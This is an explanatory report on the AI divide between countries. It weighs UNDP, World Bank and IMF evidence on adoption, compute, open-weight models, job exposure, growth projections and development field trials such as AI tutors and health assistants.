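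AI use is also growing rapidly in some poorer countries, which the averages don't show. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, use rose by about 20% in the North, compared with 36% in Thailand, 32% in Mongolia and about 25% in Viet Nam, Cambodia and Uzbekistan. Some of these countries started from a low base, but they are catching up in relative terms, which is also how economists measure whether incomes are catching up.

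The poorest countries look much worse in data on ChatGPT alone. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, according to the World Bank. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These data exaggerate the gap for middle-income countries, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They are still alarming for low-income countries, which accounted for less than 1% of global AI use in 2024, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The "developing countries" in UNDP's 70% are therefore almost entirely middle-income countries.

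None of these figures measures how intensively people use AI, and for twentieth-century technologies, intensity of use mattered more than arrival. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. The company estimates use from data its own products collect and adjusts for countries where fewer people have Windows computers.

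In a 2026 survey, the World Bank asked firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States how they used AI. About one in five small firms in the six developing countries had adopted chatbots, compared with one in four firms in the United States. This gap is surprisingly small, but the gaps were wider for more complex uses of AI.

However, the survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. So the firms in the survey are probably much more ready to use AI than the businesses where most people work.

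### Where does China fit?

China doesn't fit a simple division between rich and poor countries. The World Bank counts it as a developing country, yet it leads the world in AI patents and ranks second to the United States in known compute and private investment. Germany and Japan are much richer per person but further from the AI frontier.

On the figures for compute and capital, the main divide separates the United States and China from nearly every other country. Model performance is less concentrated. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and the best model from Israel, which ranked last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the best American one, according to Microsoft data that the Council of Economic Advisers quotes.

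If AI made China much richer, its income gap with the United States would narrow, but its gap with Bangladesh would widen. UNDP's regional totals obscure gaps within the region, because a region with 70% of AI patents can look well placed even if most of its countries hold almost none. Even China, the second-ranked country, cannot buy all the compute it wants, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022.

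### Do free models reduce the need for compute?

Chinese companies also give away some of their best models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. These are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Meta, Google, the French company Mistral and the UAE have released others.

A country that uses an open-weight model avoids the cost of training its own. xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, released in July 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The country also gains some independence, because a foreign supplier cannot switch off a model that a ministry runs on its own servers. Developers can adapt open-weight models to local needs. SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages.

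The World Bank therefore advises most developing countries to *adopt* existing AI and *adapt* it to local conditions, and to leave *advancing* the frontier to the few that can afford it. On this view, a shortage of domestic compute is a much smaller handicap than it appears from the investment figures.

But it is still a handicap. Running a large model for millions of people takes chips and reliable electricity, and adapting one takes some computing power, local-language data and people who understand both the technology and the problem. UNDP's proposal for shared regional compute makes more sense for running and adapting models than for competing with American companies to train the largest ones.

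Small AI models can run on a phone without an internet connection. Nuru, an app that uses one to diagnose crop disease, identified diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did. Such tools do one job well, but they don't give a farmer the general assistant that an office worker in Singapore uses.

Free models may also become scarcer. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020, and calls this "a closing window". Countries can keep using models they have already downloaded, but these will fall further behind the most advanced models if companies in the United States and China stop releasing new ones openly.

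## Will AI hurt poorer countries more, or help them catch up?

UNDP's "The Next Great Divergence" warns that AI could widen the gap between countries, both by destroying jobs that poorer countries cannot easily replace and by raising incomes faster in rich ones. The evidence that rich countries will gain more is stronger than the evidence that poorer countries will lose more jobs, because rich countries have far more of the jobs that AI can do.

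### Whose jobs are at risk?

UNDP's figures on jobs are about women and young people. According to its January article, about 4.7% of women's jobs are highly exposed to automation by AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. Exposure means that AI could do or assist with a job's tasks, not that employers will cut the job. The article attributes the figures to "a recent sample" without naming it. These percentages compare women with men, so they cannot show that poorer countries are more vulnerable than richer ones.

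UNDP also reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5% in recent years. A chart in its slides, based on a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, compares workers of different ages across five groups of occupations, ranked by how much AI interacts with their tasks. The top two groups count as highly exposed. Younger workers in exposed jobs appear to lose out, while older, more skilled ones may benefit. The data are American, and UNDP advises caution in a note under the chart but says the "patterns hold more widely".

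For office jobs in China and India, that is probably right. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes studies of online job adverts in both countries. In China, adverts fell after generative AI arrived, especially for entry-level posts and highly educated workers. In South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace, and entry-level workers in India were hit hardest. But a study of 84 economies found a strong effect only in high-income countries. In the others, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Adverts also measure hiring plans rather than employment, so these results can't be compared directly with the American 5%.

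The Bank's estimates for whole economies suggest that poorer countries have less to fear from automation, according to the press release for the report, World Bank (2026):

| Share of jobs that generative AI could | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Assist | 18.7% | 16.2% |

Researchers produce estimates like these by listing the tasks in each occupation and asking experts or a language model how well AI could do each one. Poorer countries score lower because more of their people farm, work in construction or run small shops. Older estimates use broader definitions but put countries in the same order. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia’s Economies* (IPS, January 2025), by IMF economists, says that AI could affect about half of jobs in the advanced economies of Asia and the Pacific but only about a quarter in the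 region's developing ones.

These figures weaken UNDP's suggestion that job losses will fall most heavily on poorer countries, but not its point about safety nets, which concerns what happens to people after they lose a job. If every job AI could automate disappeared, 142 of every 1,000 workers in the rich country would be out of work, compared with 45 in the poorer one. Suppose benefits and retraining limited those workers' losses to a fifth of their income in the rich country, while those in the poorer one lost two-thirds. The total loss would then be about 28 typical incomes in the rich country and 30 in the poorer one. These loss rates are invented, but they show how a poorer country could be hurt more even with about a third as many job losses.

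UNDP does not estimate the real rates. It gives Viet Nam and the Philippines as examples of countries without the budget for retraining, but its slides don't include how much retraining would cost there or how much their governments could spend. The World Bank reports that few people in developing countries have social insurance, and that employers or workers pay for most mid-career training. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job may therefore have to pay for her own retraining when she can least afford it.

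The exposed jobs also matter out of proportion to their number, because they are among the best available. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but other studies found that AI had no measurable effect on outsourcing, or increased it by making workers more productive.

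Poorer countries' low exposure to AI may not last. In the World Bank's scenario of rapid progress, in which AI also learns manual work, more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed by 2035. In its moderate scenario, 25% would be.

### Who pays for the electricity?

UNDP's other example of vulnerability is data centres' electricity use, which it expects to nearly triple by 2030. The World Bank expects it to double. The two projections may start from different years. Both are global totals, so they do not show which countries will be harmed.

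Data centres accounted for more than a fifth of global investment in new foreign-owned projects in 2025. Advanced economies received the most, but Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were also among the ten largest recipients. UNDP's concern about hosting "data farms" therefore applies mainly to middle-income countries for now. The Bank counts these projects as a growing source of foreign exchange, but says the number of jobs they create is still debatable. It also warns that they could raise energy prices, which would affect households and factories that never use AI.

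### Why might AI drive incomes apart?

*Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022) made a formal case for divergence before ChatGPT existed. It uses a deliberately simple model of an advanced and a developing country. The model treats AI as a separate type of capital, called "robots", that can do the work of people and becomes more productive over time.

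The advanced country starts with more robots because replacing a worker there saves more in wages, and because it has more of the ordinary buildings and machinery that robots need. It therefore gains more when robots improve. For example, if robots do 20% of the work in one country and 5% in another, making them 10% more productive raises output by roughly 2% in the first and 0.5% in the second.

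Better robots also make investment in the advanced country more profitable. If investors can move their money freely, they shift some of it there from the developing country. The developing country then has less capital to produce with, and its GDP falls for a time.

In an extended version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers. The goods those workers make become cheaper, so a country that exports them can buy fewer imports with the same exports. Alonso and colleagues explained in the 2020 working paper that, in this version, a country with many unskilled workers may become permanently poorer.

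This would be much worse than growing slowly, but whether it happens depends on which workers AI replaces. Generative AI mostly does office work, and most of the jobs the World Bank estimates are at risk require education. If AI mainly makes skilled services cheaper, poorer countries that import them could gain. The model would apply better to capable factory robots. The Bank thinks these could make cheap labour less of an advantage and close off the route by which several Asian countries grew rich.

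### How large is the gap in the IMF's model?

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper from April 2025, put numbers on the difference. They started with an assumed productivity gain in a benchmark country and scaled it for each region:

**Regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access**

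Preparedness is the IMF index that UNDP also uses, exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect, and access is whether a region can obtain the chips, data and models. In the main scenarios every region has full access. The IMF's model of the world economy then turns the productivity gains into GDP, allowing for investment and trade:

| Region | Extra GDP after ten years, low case | High case |
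|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Every group ends up richer than it would without AI, but the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries. Much of this difference follows from the assumptions. Low-income countries score 0.35 for preparedness and the United States 0.77, so the formula more than halves their gain before exposure reduces it further. The results are unreliable if the preparedness index is a poor guide to who will benefit.

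The projected widening is also small. In the IMF's high case, the ratio of American to low-income GDP rises by about 2.6% over ten years, or roughly a quarter of a percent a year. A country that was already growing two percentage points faster than the United States would keep catching up at nearly the same pace. But the original Great Divergence was slow too. The income ratio grew 3.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, an average of about 0.76% a year. The IMF's high case would widen the gap at about a third of that pace.

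Restrictions on technology would widen the gap between countries. Cerutti and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which limited access halves productivity gains in developing countries other than China. These countries lose about one percentage point of GDP on average compared with the main scenario, and the effect on the United States becomes more than three times the effect on low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap but does not close it. The model leaves out unemployment and the early slump in productivity that can occur while firms reorganise around a new technology.

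A newer IMF paper suggests that the timing of adoption matters most. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, published in August, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) expect economies to diverge temporarily, though possibly for a long time, because advanced economies tend to adopt AI earlier and gain from it immediately.

### Could AI add two points of growth a year?

UNDP's estimate of two or more extra percentage points of growth a year is far higher than the IMF's, and UNDP doesn't say in the slides which countries the estimate applies to. Two points a year compounds to about 22% over ten years. This falls within the range of estimates that the Council of Economic Advisers collected, but that range is so wide, from 1% to more than 45%, that almost any estimate would fall within it.

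The estimates differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over. Daron Acemoglu assumed that companies would profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks in the United States over ten years, and save 27% of the labour cost of each. He estimated that productivity would rise by about 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that AI could affect 60% of tasks, that using it would be profitable for half of those, and that it would save 40% of the labour cost. Their median estimate was a 6.8% rise in productivity.

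The World Bank's 2026 report has newer scenarios for potential growth, meaning the rate an economy can sustain, in the 2020s. In the most optimistic one, AI raises it from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. The table shows what these gains would amount to if they lasted ten years:

| Estimate | Published | Applies to | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
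| Acemoglu | 2024 | United States | 0.7% (productivity) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Developed countries | 6.8% (productivity) |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | April 2025 | United States | 5.4% (GDP) |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | April 2025 | Low-income countries | 2.7% (GDP) |
| UNDP | December 2025 | Not stated | 22% or more (GDP) |
| World Bank, most optimistic | August 2026 | Advanced economies | 26% (potential GDP) |
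| World Bank, most optimistic | August 2026 | Developing economies | 8% (potential GDP) |

UNDP's two percentage points are therefore possible for rich countries if AI does very well, but they are more than double the Bank's best case for developing countries. The lowest estimates already look out of date. The Bank cites a study that found that American labour productivity was 2.2% higher in 2026 than forecasters had expected in January 2020, and attributed the difference to AI. Labour productivity is a broader measure than the one Acemoglu used, but 2.2% is still a large gain so early.

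In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, developing economies' lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would keep catching up, but at less than half the speed. Their lead in growth per person would be even smaller, because their populations are growing faster.

About two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains arises because advanced economies use AI more widely, and the rest comes from their mix of jobs. In the Bank's main scenario, the gap in the share of people using AI grows from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035, and the Bank sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries. The UN's independent AI panel issued a similar warning on 1 July 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

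### The case for catching up

The World Bank nevertheless says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act quickly on power, internet access, skills and institutions. This can't be a forecast of income, because in the Bank's best case a developing economy would grow by about 61% in a decade, while a century of growth at the rate without AI would make it more than fifty times larger.

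The claim makes more sense for expertise. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers can take generations, and AI could give people some of their knowledge much sooner. The same tool may be worth more in a district with no eye specialist than in a city with hundreds, so poorer countries could gain more from some uses of AI, even if they use it less overall.

Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. The cost of AI has fallen. In 2022, the smallest model that was roughly as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the internal values that store what a model has learned. By 2024, the smallest such model had 3.8 billion and could run on a laptop. This makes the first two steps of the Bank's "adopt, adapt, advance" framework affordable for many more countries.

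But a country that doesn't own a large model can still depend on one. Rori, a mathematics tutor that the Bank presents as an example of small AI, uses a large model in a distant data centre. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026) pointed out in September that most economies in South-East and East Asia likewise rent the most advanced AI from a few foreign providers. A price rise or an export ban could therefore interrupt a service that costs almost nothing today.

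The best evidence for the Bank's optimism comes from trials and field studies:

| Place | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Rori taught mathematics by text message in two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | About one extra year of learning, at roughly $5 per student |
| Kenya | PROMPTS answered questions from pregnant women and new mothers at 40 health facilities | Women knew more and sought care more often |
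| Bangladesh | Software produced images to screen for a diabetic eye disease | Nearly 40% more patients screened per day |
| Telangana, India | A forecasting system warned small farmers about the weather | Some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms; others saved as much as $560 |
| Kenya | A WhatsApp assistant advised small business owners | Stronger businesses improved; weaker ones did worse |

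The result from Ghana is remarkable, and differences between the students are unlikely to explain it because the trial was randomised. The trial of PROMPTS was also randomised. However, some outcomes in the table are less convincing than others. Screening more patients improves health only if the diagnoses are right and treatment is available, and farmers who spend more on their farms don't necessarily earn more from them.

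Other projects failed. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods. A medical tool in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned from practice in high-income countries. Nobody knows how typical the successes are, since only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care.

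Even if AI tools reliably succeeded in trials, poorer countries would not necessarily catch up. The trials compare people who had an AI tool with people who did not, usually in the same country. The gap between countries narrows only if AI helps poorer countries more than rich ones, and students in rich countries can use AI tutors too.

The business assistant in Kenya shows how the gains can go to those who were already ahead. Owners of weaker businesses tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit them, while successful owners asked for more specific advice and used it better. In China, too, AI raised productivity most in large firms and firms that were already productive.

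Data from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, show a similar pattern between countries. Richer countries tend to use Claude more, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Singapore uses it 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest. People in countries that use Claude less are more likely to hand over a whole task, even after allowing for the kinds of task they do, while people in countries that use it more tend to work with it and learn. Poorer countries have many jobs that AI could assist, but their early users often automate tasks instead. These users are a small and probably unusual group, so their habits may not last.

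*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that people use AI for learning everywhere, including in low-income countries, and concluded that poorer countries' ability to catch up may depend on how well models handle local languages.

In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper from September, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that the outcome depends on whether AI mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms or makes it cheaper for everyone else to adopt technology. If it mainly helps the skilled, countries with little human capital will fall further behind. They advise governments to monitor which is happening, and to use AI in ways that lower the cost of learning instead of concentrating only on access. The Kenyan business assistant is an example of the first effect and the Ghanaian tutor of the second.
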